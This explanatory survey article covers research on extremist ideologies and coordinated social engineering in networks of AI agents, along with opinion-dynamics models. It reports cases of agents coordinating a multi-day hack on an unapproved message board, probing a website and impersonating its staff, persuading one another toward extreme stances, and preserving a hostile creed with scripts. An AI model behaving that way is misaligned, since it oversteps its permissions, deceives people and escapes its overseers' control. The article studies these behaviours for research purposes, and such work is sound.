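# Extremist ideology and coordinated social engineering in networks of AI agents

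## What the question asks, and how networks of agents work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in groups that divide up software projects, post on shared forums or stand in for voters or depositors in social simulations. Two claims about such groups have drawn attention in 2026. One is that a network of agents could produce and spread an extremist ideology. The other is that a network could run social engineering campaigns, in which many agents together deceive or pressure a target. In both claims, no human directs the process.

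The hardest part of the question is whether agents do this without human direction. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, put the words "without human direction" in the headline of a university news article, but in the simulation it describes, people set the goal and told the agents which accounts were their teammates. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideologies that pass from agent to agent in ordinary messages. They say such ideas could arise without anyone designing them, but in their experiments the researchers chose each ideology and planted it in the first agent. To judge either claim, readers need to know what people supplied and what the agents did themselves, which requires some knowledge of what an agent is made of.

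### What an agent consists of

The backbone model is the language model that produces an agent's responses. It takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing between calls, so any continuity the agent appears to have comes from the software around the model.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe that software in detail in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Some agents used Claude Opus as their underlying model and others used Kimi K2.5. Each agent's tools, the actions it could call on, included email, the chat service Discord and a command line. Its persona (the character or profile it is told to adopt) and operating instructions were stored in text files that the software gave the model on every turn. Its memory was also stored in files, as a curated set of long-term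 notes and a daily log. The agent could edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so a conversation could change the text that defined the agent.

OpenClaw also has two ways of starting an agent without a human message. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and scheduled jobs run at set times. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents hardly used either. Humans initiated most actions, and the agents kept asking for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to work autonomously. But this finding comes from an early framework in one laboratory, and it doesn't establish a limit on what agents can do without human direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents at OpenAI that used an unapproved message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging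 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How one agent's text reaches another

Classical models of opinion give every simulated person a number for their opinion and a rule for changing it, such as moving a tenth of the way toward the average of one's neighbours. The modeller can read the number at any time and work out from the rule where the population will go. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, point out that an agent running on a language model has no such number. In each round the software assembles a context, which is all the text the model reads before it responds:

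c = Concat(p, m, q, r)

Concat means joining pieces of text end to end. The first piece, p, is the persona with its standing instructions; m is the memory the agent has built up before this round; q is the task; and r is whatever has reached the agent from other agents. The network decides what goes into r. Chen and colleagues linked each of 104 agents to about six others, whereas on Moltbook, a social network for agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, r can come from strangers. The response y is then a sample from the backbone given that text:

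y ~ P( · | c)

The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of c, and the software draws one. Two runs from the same context can therefore produce different responses.

Other agents can influence a model only through the words they add to r. A message's authority or urgency has an effect only by changing the probabilities of what the model writes next. The response then enters the neighbours' contexts in the following round, where it can influence them in the same way. Because r is short-lived, a message drops out of view unless the agent copies it, or its own reaction to it, into m, which it sees again every round. Chen and colleagues gave their ordinary agents a first-person diary that worked this way. In one set-up used by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the software wiped the conversation after every meeting between two agents, so an idea survived only if an agent had written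 it to a file. Some agents wrote it into the persona file, which moved another agent's text from r into p.

The effect of extreme agents on a network depends on the underlying model as well as the message. Chen and colleagues placed five agents with fixed extreme positions in a simulated congressional election and compared four models. With all four, the population average moved between 2.5 and 2.9 points toward the extreme on a seven-point scale after one round. The shift persisted with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it shrank to 0.9 points over the next four rounds. No one could have predicted this difference from the prompts, which is why the team argues that such effects have to be studied by running the interaction.

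In a hypothetical example, an agent on a forum for coding agents posts that human reviewers will keep deleting agents' work until agents lock them out, and asks every reader to pass this on. The post enters the contexts of three agents.

The first agent has the persona of a campaigner for AI rights and no task. It repeats the post almost word for word and saves it to memory. The second has ordinary instructions to be helpful and a bug to fix. It replies that agents and reviewers should agree on clearer rules for deletions, and saves that sentence instead. The third has been warned in its instructions about messages containing requests to pass them on, so it declines and goes back to work. In the next round, an agent that hears only from the second will read a mild complaint about procedure that doesn't mention the lockout. The first agent will still have the hostile version in its context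 long after the post has disappeared from the feed.

Papadopoulos and colleagues observed all three outcomes. Ideologies that stayed intact over many handovers often included orders to copy the text verbatim. Others softened as each agent put them in its own words. After some handovers, a creed of American dominance became a remark about depending on a particular kind of Linux computer. A short warning in the instructions made agents almost immune, and idle agents were more susceptible than busy ones.

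### What would count as an extremist ideology

Berger (2018), in *Extremism*, identifies extremism by the structure of a belief rather than by heated language. An in-group is the "us" with which people share an identity, and an out-group is the "them" whom that identity excludes. Extremism is the belief that the in-group cannot succeed or survive unless it acts with hostility toward the out-group, and an extremist ideology is a shared set of beliefs that treats such hostility as necessary. Hostile action ranges from verbal attack through discrimination to violence and genocide. The need for it must be unconditional, so that the in-group's fortunes and the hostility, in Berger's words, "can never be separated". Rivals in sport or business usually fall outside the definition because they can win without sabotage. Someone who disapproves of a religion's tenets also falls outside it, but someone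 who wants all the religion's adherents arrested or deported falls inside. Berger adds that most broad identities are not extremist, and that extremist ideologies define narrow identities and police who belongs.

This criterion doesn't require the in-group to be human. Agents might write of AI systems as "us" and humans as "them", or take a side in a human conflict. The criterion also excludes many views that merely sound odd. Two of the ideologies that Papadopoulos and colleagues planted were a passion for whales and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration, and neither requires an enemy. Their "AI supremacy" ideology comes much closer to meeting the criterion, above all in a run where one agent declared another a "Hostile Artifact" and urged the rest to purge it.

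The meaning of "belief" is less clear for a system that observers know only by its words and actions. Shapira and colleagues use words like this only to describe observable behaviour and self-reports, with no claim about inner experience. On that reading, an agent holds an extremist belief if it tends to produce text and actions that fit the belief across many contexts. Berger's use of "never" suggests a test in which researchers offer the agent a way for its in-group to prosper without harming anyone, and see whether it still calls for hostility.

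Berger defines radicalization as a process in which people's views of an out-group grow more negative or they endorse more hostile acts against it. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use a related definition for agents, in which beliefs become progressively more extreme, often with more willingness to endorse violence. They had one agent try to radicalize another and gave the target a questionnaire every five turns. It asked how important the belief was, how much warmer the target felt toward supporters than toward opponents, how much money and time it would commit, and whether it accepted violent protest and war. These questions measure the intensity of a belief better than its ideological content. For example, one belief on their list is that mountains are more inspiring than beaches, and an agent could commit a large sum of money to promoting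 it without believing that anyone's survival depends on harming people who prefer beaches.

Reports of "radicalized agents" can refer to quite different things. The weakest case is an extreme sentence, which may come from an unlucky sample, a persona the agent is playing or the wording of a question. Seckin and colleagues got different results when they rephrased their question about going to war. A stable stance is one the agent expresses again when asked later, after other messages have arrived. The same team asked each target its questions nine times and found only modest variation, but they did so before trying to radicalize it. The repetition is therefore evidence that the starting belief was stable, and they leave it to future work whether the radicalized position would survive counterarguments. The Claude agents in the election simulation moved a long way and then moved back, so measuring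 them only after the first round would have been misleading.

A stance shared by many agents is a further step, but counting the agents that hold it does not show that it spread between them. A thousand copies of one model with the same persona may agree without communicating. Holding a stance is also different from acting on it. The agents in Seckin and colleagues' study pledged money only by giving a figure on a questionnaire. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as converted based on its memory file, and looked at behaviour separately in their AI supremacy runs. Agents in those runs quite often wrote scripts to preserve the creed on the machine, but they sent commands over the network in only one of 20 trials.

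### Social engineering, influence campaigns and the human share

Social engineering is deceiving or pressuring a target into giving access, information or consent that it should have withheld. The target may be an agent. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, one researcher persuaded an agent she did not own to reset its email account to protect a secret she had told it. An influence campaign, which researchers also call an information operation, is organised posting and amplification under misleading identities, meant to shift opinion. It needs an audience, whereas a social engineer may need only one password from one employee. Both can use false identities and groups of speakers who pretend to be independent of one another.

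The table sorts cases by how much of a harmful act a human specified, using a classification made for this reference. All four examples are invented and concern a property company that wants to empty a building.

| Level of human direction | What the human supplied | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | The content | A manager writes a letter in the name of the city housing office and has twenty agents send it to the tenants. |
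| Goal-directed | The manipulative goal | The manager tells the agents to convince tenants that the building is unsafe. The agents invent the identities, the wording and the timing. |
| Unrequested | A legitimate task | The manager asks the agents to collect missing lease forms by Friday. To get them sooner, the agents pose as the housing office. |
| Undirected | No task that led there | Agents left running with nothing to do begin telling one another that tenants are a threat to them and have to go. |

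Only unrequested and undirected cases meet the condition that no human directs the process. Much of the experimental work belongs in the higher rows of the table. The extreme agents in the study by Chen and colleagues are close to scripted, because a prompt fixed their position down to the numerical ratings and the underlying model chose only the wording. The influencer in the radicalization experiment had a manipulative goal, as did the propaganda agents in the article by Ballon. IO Factory, a research system described by Olejnik, had a lot of autonomy but was still goal-directed. Its AI manager and AI operators ran whole influence operations and chose every individual action, but people had specified beforehand what to influence, in which direction and within what limits.

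A single run can contain more than one level. In their coding experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues instructed the first agent in its prompt to spread its creed and gave the other agents only a programming task. Some of those agents passed the creed on, although no human had told them to.

One case of the unrequested level occurred on a real system, where agents added deception of their own under pressure that their testers had designed. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed the research institute's site and impersonated its staff. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian news report, the testers had not explicitly told the agents to break in or pose as employees, but had deliberately set a goal that no agent could reach and repeatedly ordered the agents never to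 give up.

Undirected cases are the hardest to establish, because an agent's persona, a forum's theme or the underlying model's training can all steer the agent toward a subject even if no one assigned it.

### What "emergent" claims

An emergent pattern is one that belongs to the group, that no one specified, and that does not follow from any single agent. Bariach (2026) and co-author Harry Law argue for taking such patterns seriously in their essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*. They describe populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning each agent separately, and they argue that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned as a whole.

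Whether a behaviour is emergent is a separate question from whether a human directed the agents. If ten agents are each told to push a hashtag and the hashtag spreads, nothing has emerged. But suppose the ten agents are told only the goal and who their teammates are, and they start to recycle one another's most successful posts. That behaviour may well be emergent, even though a human chose the propaganda. A surprising outcome doesn't prove emergence, because almost any outcome is hard to calculate in advance with language-model agents.

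A more useful check, based on the context formula, is to run the same agents with the same personas, memories and tasks but leave r empty. If they write hostile posts just as often, the hostility comes from the backbone or the instructions, and the network has only increased the number of posts.

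## How a single agent's stated views become extreme

An agent's stated views can change while its backbone model stays the same. Researchers have measured such changes in copies of one model that talked to each other without a task, in agents whose manager kept rejecting their work, and in agents that another agent tried to persuade. Only the persuaders had instructions to make anyone more extreme. The persuasion experiment was also the only one in which researchers asked agents about violence, so the best evidence of movement toward extremism comes from the experiment in which humans directed the agents most.

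### Copies of one model in conversation

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on tests of the model, Anthropic described connecting two copies of it and giving them little more than an invitation such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained the spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. Anthropic reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

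The 90–100% figure refers to talk about consciousness. Anthropic said only that "most" conversations reached the spiritual stage, and the share was much lower when the conversation had a purpose. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, some of them harmful, it reached the blissful state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. In one test, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, but Claude drifted away from the harmful role. It began by planning darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments, and ended with Zen-like lines about a gateless gate.

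A feedback loop is a plausible explanation. These agents had no persona, no memory and hardly any task, so after a few turns their contexts consisted almost entirely of each other's messages. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply contains 10% more spiritual language than the message before it. The amount roughly doubles after seven replies and grows seventeenfold after thirty, although no single reply looks odd next to the one it answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the drift to games of Chinese whispers with AI art, in which repeated copying ends in caricature. Jake Eaton also described the conversations as a kind of feedback loop in *Claude Finds God*, his interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish. Another result from the Opus 4 card fits this account. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns,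 having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but typically not having reached the spiritual stage.

The direction in which a conversation drifts depends on the model, and the loop amplifies whatever lean the model already has. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 conversations of thirty turns with each of several models, using the same set-up for all of them. Each conversation started from some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context." The blissful ending appeared in 32% of the conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Copies of Opus 4.6 mostly ended by sending single emoji back and forth (57%), while copies of Mythos Preview mostly ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish the conversation (55%). Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations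 between copies of Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

The effect seems weaker when agents have a task. In Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which covers Opus 4.1, an auditor agent produced 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models, mostly about extreme scenarios such as a user trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Spiritual declarations were rare, with no clear change from Opus 4, although Opus 4.1 drifted into bliss in about a third of its idle conversations. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that having a task weakened the effect for the ideologies they planted.

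None of this is extremism in Berger's sense, because a creed of universal unity has no out-group and calls for no hostility. Anthropic also reported that it had seen no other state comparable to spiritual bliss in Opus 4, so these tests give no evidence that idle copies of that model settle on hatred. The finding is still relevant because it shows that two agents can arrive at an intense, shared stance that no person assigned to them, which makes this an undirected case. The set-up still influenced the conversation somewhat, since telling an AI that it may talk freely with another AI makes their own nature an obvious subject.

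### Work that a manager keeps rejecting

In 2026, news outlets reported that overworked AI agents had turned Marxist. The study behind these reports is by the economists Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, and its primary account is Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*. They gave their agents no ideological prompts. Each agent learned that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarize a technical document according to a strict rubric. The team ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

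| What varied | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The work | Quick acceptance with clear feedback, or five to six rounds of rejection without explanation |
| The pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or skewed toward a human-operated system |
| The manager | Collaborative and respectful, or curt and hierarchical |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

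That makes 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. In the grinding version of the work, the manager rejected adequate summaries and wrote only that they still didn't fully meet the rubric. Afterwards every agent answered survey questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe to their AI models. The agents also had to write tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

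Grinding work lowered the agents' ratings of the system's legitimacy. The shift was only about 2% to 5% of the scale, but Free Systems considers it meaningful in standardized terms, with the largest effect in Sonnet 4.5 (Cohen's d of −0.6). Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. For example, a drop of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is 5% of the six-point range. If answers typically vary by 0.5 points between sessions, d is −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6. An effect of this size stands out from the usual variation between sessions, but a 0.3-point shift does not turn a moderate agent into a radical one.

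Agreement rose most with the statement "Society needs radical restructuring." Sonnet 4.5 also became noticeably more supportive of redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more likely to agree that AI companies should treat their models fairly, but the other two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not. In the written pieces, the words "unionize" and "hierarchy" best distinguished the agents with grinding work from the others. One Sonnet 4.5 agent, quoted by ThePrint, wrote, "Without collective voice, 'merit' becomes whatever management says it is."

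Neither the manager's manner nor the pay made much difference to the agents' attitudes, although the news article *Overworked AI agents turn Marxist* blames "unrelenting and meanspirited taskmasters". "Overwork" is not quite right either, because the grinding condition combined more rounds of work, a longer conversation, and rejection that made no sense. The design can't show which of these mattered. Giving an agent six rounds of work with useful feedback each time would help to separate them, and I expect unexplained rejection to matter more than the amount of work.

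Hall and his co-authors argue that their estimates are conservative because the treatment was mild, and real deployments could be much worse than six rejections. That may be true, but it is an extrapolation. In the experiment, unlike in most workplaces, someone asked the agents for their political opinions as soon as they had finished.

The team tested whether the views passed to later agents in a smaller follow-up, which they describe as preliminary. After the task, they asked each agent to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but nearly always described the working conditions. One Gemini 3 Pro agent warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and told it to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the work. Those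 given notes from grinding sessions expressed more disaffected views, on average, than those given notes from easy sessions.

This inheritance is limited, because the researchers requested and delivered the notes, and the views passed only once, from one agent to its successor. Nobody has used this design to show that the effect survives a long chain of successors, or that it spreads between agents that choose what to share. But many real agents write memory files for later sessions, and a company that checked those files for political content would find little in notes like these, which passed on the effect through complaints about working conditions.

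The researchers in this study varied ordinary features of a job. They did not ask the agents to adopt the resulting attitudes, and no one was trying to make the agents lose faith in the system in order to use them. The attitudes also fall well short of an extremist ideology, since supporting unions requires no hostility toward anyone and even "radical restructuring" can be peaceful. The researchers did not measure whether the agents were willing to harm anyone, and they left it to later work to test whether disaffected agents would shirk or sabotage their tasks.

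### Deliberate persuasion

Seckin and colleagues (September 2026) directly tested whether one agent can radicalize another. Both agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The target agent played a human, using one of 3,309 personas. The team based each persona on one respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, and included the respondent's age, work, family, religion, politics and trust in other people. One persona was Yolanda Cruz, a 34-year-old mother of three who works part-time as an administrative assistant, considers herself slightly conservative and thinks you can't be too careful with people.

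Before the experiment, the influencer chatted with the target to identify a belief that mattered to the target. The examples in the paper are mild, such as "Retirement enhances quality of life." The target then supplied a distinct second belief that followed naturally from the first, which the team calls a consonant belief. For example, a target who believes that time outdoors improves well-being might add that fresh air and hard work promote clarity of mind. Finally, the target read ten trivial statements about things like tea, roses and rainy days, and chose the one that resonated with it least. The software left this phase out of the later conversation.

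The influencer and the target then talked for 30 turns. The influencer pushed the belief the target already cared about in the resonance condition, and the trivial one in the persuasion condition. Each condition had its own control, in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. The target answered the questionnaire every five turns, and the software kept these answers out of the conversation too, so that they couldn't affect later turns.

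The questionnaire's six measures used different scales. Importance and the two questions about violence, one on protest and one on war, were rated on five-point scales. Affective polarization was the difference between two warmth ratings from 0 to 100, one for supporters and one for opponents. The target stated its time in hours per week and its money in dollars per month, and the team took the logarithm of the money because such amounts vary very widely.

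For the resonance condition, the team compared eight tactics. In seven of them, the influencer could arouse emotion, give emotional support, build up the target's sense of agency, agree with its opinions, flatter it, criticize its opponents, or make any plausible claim, whether or not evidence supported it. In the eighth, the influencer could choose its own approach. The team always instructed it to push the target "into being more extreme" during the conversation.

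To compare resonance with persuasion, Seckin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences:

Δ = (Rᵁ − Rᶜ) − (Pᵁ − Pᶜ)

R and P are the average scores on one measure under resonance and persuasion. U marks conversations with the unrestricted influencer and C marks the neutral controls. Here is the calculation with invented numbers for hours per week after 20 turns:

| Belief under discussion | Influencer pushes (U) | Influencer stays neutral (C) | Difference |
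|---|---|---|---|
| Important to the target (R) | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Trivial (P) | 14 | 4 | 10 |

Δ is 18 − 10 = 8, so pushing the important belief added eight more hours than pushing the trivial one. Comparing 30 with 14 directly would give 16, but half of that gap exists because the target spends more time on the important belief even when nobody pushes it.

In the real data, Δ was positive on all six measures and grew during the conversation. It was also positive at the start, which Seckin and colleagues attribute to the target already caring more about the important belief. I don't think that explains it, because the formula should subtract this difference. If the target starts at 10 hours in both resonance conversations and 2 hours in both persuasion conversations, then Δ is 0 − 0 = 0. A positive Δ at the start must have another cause, such as the influencer's opening messages or a chance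 difference between the groups. The growth in Δ is better evidence that resonance has a stronger effect than persuasion.

Persuasion on trivial beliefs also worked, raising all six measures above the control. Willingness to go to war stayed higher throughout. The effect on support for violent protest was much weaker. That support fell at first with or without pressure from the influencer, and persuasion produced a small, statistically significant increase over the control only after about ten turns. With thousands of simulated people, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The paper shows effect sizes only in charts, and its confidence intervals measure variation between personas, not how much the result would change with another model or wording.

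All eight tactics had a stronger effect than the neutral control under resonance. Most of the movement came early, after which the measures levelled off or fell. No tactic had the strongest effect on every measure, but criticizing opponents produced the strongest commitments of time and the greatest acceptance of violence. This tactic comes closest to extremism as Berger defines it, because it gives the belief an enemy. But it produced less affective polarization than the others, because the influencer sometimes attacked the belief itself, or one of the agents mixed up supporters and opponents. The target ended up colder toward supporters than toward opponents in 4.3% of conversations with this tactic, against about 2.5% overall. Once the team removed those cases, the tactic no longer produced less polarization than the others.

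Mistakes like these show the limits of Llama-3.1-8B, which is far weaker than the models companies use for agents in 2026. The team's published replication uses Qwen3-8B, another small open model, which showed the same pattern. Larger models might resist better, or they might be more persuasive in the influencer's role. The election simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that the choice of underlying model matters.

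The influencer's instructions create a less obvious problem. To keep the influencer's position fixed, the team told it that it felt 100 out of 100 toward supporters and 0 toward opponents, spent 80 hours a week on the belief and would pay $10,000 a month for it. The team gave the neutral influencer 50 for both groups, zero hours and zero dollars. The questionnaire measures these same quantities, so if the influencer mentioned its 80 hours in conversation, a target that simply copied the number would look radicalized. The two questions about violence are a cleaner test because the instructions didn't mention protest or war, and one of the two shows only a small, late effect of persuasion.

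The experiment was goal-directed, so whatever the size of the effect, it is evidence that agents are vulnerable to someone who wants to radicalize them. It did not measure how often an agent would try to radicalize others without instructions, so it would be a mistake to read the paper's title as a claim that agents radicalize one another when left alone.

### Sycophancy, role-play and belief

The evidence in each of these experiments is text written by an agent, which could have explanations other than a change of belief. One is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. (Seckin and colleagues also use the word for a tactic in which the influencer flatters its target.) Another is role-play, in which the model writes what a character in this situation would plausibly say.

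Seckin and colleagues anticipated the objection that their targets were only agreeing or inflating their numbers. In people, strengthening one belief tends to strengthen related ones. If the target had acquired something like a real conviction, the consonant belief should strengthen too, and unrelated beliefs should not. While the influencer pushed the important belief, the researchers gave the target the same questionnaire about the consonant belief and the trivial one. Answers about the consonant belief rose along with those about the important one, while answers about the trivial belief stayed low and fairly stable.

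This is good evidence against general inflation, because a target that inflated all its ratings would also have raised them for tea and rainy days. I find it much weaker as evidence against sycophancy. A sycophantic target whose partner raves about the outdoors would be expected to praise fresh air too, but not tea, which the partner never mentioned. The consonant belief was also hardly independent, since the target had named it because it followed from the important one.

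Another weakness is that the team compared the consonant belief with the statement the target had picked as the one it cared about least, so some of the gap probably existed before the influencer started pushing. Better controls would have been the same consonant belief after a neutral conversation, or an unrelated belief that the target did care about. A second influencer could also argue the opposite case afterwards. If the target then pledged its money to the other side, agreement with whichever influencer it was talking to would be the better explanation, whereas arguing back would be stronger evidence of a stable stance.

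Role-play is even harder to rule out, because the target had instructions to chat "like a real person", and a person who listens to a zealous friend for 30 turns may well get carried away. Sometimes the target dropped the role and explained that it was an AI without feelings, time or money. This almost never happened early on, but it reached 6–8% of answers by the end of the resonance conversations. The team suggests that the beliefs may have become extreme enough to set off the model's guardrails, the safety training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Leaving these answers out didn't change the overall pattern. But the answers do indicate that the enthusiasm belonged to the character, because it vanished as soon as the model dropped the role.

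Views about AI itself are just as sensitive to context. For the Opus 4 system card, the outside group Eleos AI Research interviewed the model about its moral status. By default the model was uncertain, but simple differences in prompting could make it declare "I am a person" and condemn the denial of its personhood, or describe models as "sophisticated pattern-matching systems, not conscious beings." Readers of an agent's angry post about the treatment of AI systems therefore need to see the prompt before concluding anything about the model.

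Sycophancy fits the conversations between copies of Claude, where each copy kept praising what the other had just written. It fits the workload study poorly, because the manager expressed no political opinions for the agents to echo, and an agent eager to please its manager would more likely have defended the system. Role-play fits that study much better. Free Systems accepts this and suggests that the agents took on the personas of people who do grinding work, whose complaints are common in the text that models learn from. Some of the agents' writing also showed awareness of being in a study, so they may have guessed what kind of answer the researchers wanted.

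Free Systems adds that role-play can have real consequences. An agent that decides insurance claims or shortlists job applicants may decide differently in one persona than in another, whether or not anything about the persona is genuine. I agree, but whether the agent is playing a role still matters in practice, because a role should end when the text that supports it is cleared from the context. The notes are therefore the most worrying detail in the workload study. Two or three paragraphs were enough to carry some of the disaffection into a new session, where the work was easy and nobody had rejected anything.

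## How one view takes over a population of agents

Whether a view spreads beyond one agent depends on how other agents respond when they see it around them. Sociologists and physicists have modelled this for decades, using simulated people who follow simple rules. Much of their work concerns persistent minorities (also called zealots or committed minorities), small groups that never change their position while everyone else can. In one well-known model, such a group quickly converts the whole population once its share passes a tipping point of about 10%. Experiments with language models have since found tipping points anywhere from zero to 67%, and in one simulation a single extremist seemed to have as much effect as ten.

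### Where the 10% figure comes from

Conformity means changing one's answer to match a group's. The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1951 that people conformed in about 32% of trials in which everyone else gave the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts his test to language models by showing each model the same wrong answer from seven earlier participants. The results of such tests depend heavily on their wording. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents running on GPT-4o-mini conformed 55–65% of the time in groups of 10 to 40. But the prompt gave most of them a private dissenting belief and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so conformity was part of the task.

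The voter model is the simplest account of how individual conformity adds up. At each step, the simulation picks an agent at random, and that agent copies the opinion of another random agent. Zealots never copy anyone, but others can copy them. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) gives the rate at which one of two opinions, "plus", gains ground on "minus":

dx/dt = (s − x)(x + z₊) − x(s − x + z₋)

Here s is the share of the population that is open to persuasion, x is the share that is open to persuasion and currently on the plus side, and z₊ and z₋ are the shares of zealots on each side. The first product counts agents who switch from minus to plus, and the second counts those who switch back. Multiplying out leaves something much simpler:

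dx/dt = (s − x)z₊ − xz₋

Ordinary agents convert one another equally often in both directions, so on average only the zealots shift the balance. If all the zealots are on the plus side, x rises until it equals s. This takes ten times longer with 1% zealots than with 10%, but it happens in both cases, so the model has no tipping point. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) shows that zealots on both sides prevent consensus. The shape of the network also matters. Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* shows that one zealot can bring an infinite population to unanimity if agents copy only their neighbours on a line or a flat grid, but not in three dimensions.

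A tipping point appears when a single exposure isn't enough to convert an agent. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) studies a version of the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to agree on a name for something. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion, it adds the opinion to its own. If the listener already holds it, both agents keep only that opinion.

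An agent that holds B and hears A from a zealot therefore becomes undecided. It converts if it hears A again, but it returns to B if it hears B first, which is more likely when most of the population holds B. The equation for the share of agents that hold only B includes both effects:

dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

n_A, n_B and n_AB are the shares of ordinary agents that hold A, B and both, and p is the share of zealots, who all hold A. The last term describes how zealots make agents that hold B undecided, and the term before it describes how the majority wins undecided agents back.

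With 5% zealots, the model settles at a point where about 89% of the population still holds only B. Just below the tipping point, at p = 0.09789, that share is 65%, and just above it, zero. An observer who tracked only the size of the majority would see a modest decline and then a collapse. In a finite population the zealots always win eventually, so the 10% figure marks where a takeover becomes fast. The expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents below the tipping point, but only logarithmically above it.

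It also depends on assumptions that few real networks meet. It assumes that everyone else starts with B, that B has no zealots of its own, that any agent can meet any other, that all agents speak equally often, and that they face no penalty for changing their minds. Xie and colleagues found similar behaviour on two kinds of sparse random network, though the tipping point moved somewhat. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) dropped the assumption of equal activity and found that only about a tenth as many zealots were needed if they were highly communicative. Dividing the population into communities made a takeover harder. Equal activity is probably the least realistic assumption for AI agents, which can post around the clock at little cost.

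### Group preferences that no agent had alone

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) had language models play the naming game. In each game of the main version, two random agents from a population of 24 each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five games and the points it had earned in them. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, so the agents had no reason to aim for general agreement.

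The agents agreed on a single letter anyway, by about the fifteenth round with three of the four models, and populations of 200 agents also converged. More surprisingly, when the team reduced the choice to Q and M, groups mostly settled on M, even though the same agents picked each letter about half the time when their memory was empty. The team then started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced zealots who always played the other. The table shows both results.

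| Backbone model | Agents choosing M with no memory | Runs in which the group settled on M | Zealots needed to overturn M | Zealots needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

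The group's preference came from how agents reacted to failed games. In its second game, a Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and it treated both letters almost alike. But in the third game, an agent that had failed twice chose M 85% of the time if its latest partner had played M. In the mirror-image case, where the latest partner had played Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the likely histories, this raised the probability of choosing M to 56%. Later partners were then more likely to meet M, which made M more likely to match and so to be kept.

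This result passes a strict test for emergence because the same agents gave different answers alone and together. Nobody told the agents to prefer M, and a safety test on a single agent with no memory would not have detected the preference. The effect wasn't equally strong everywhere, however. Claude's 26 runs out of 40 could be due to chance (two-sided binomial test, p-value of about 0.08), and so could the 24 out of 40 in which Llama 3 populations chose F over J.

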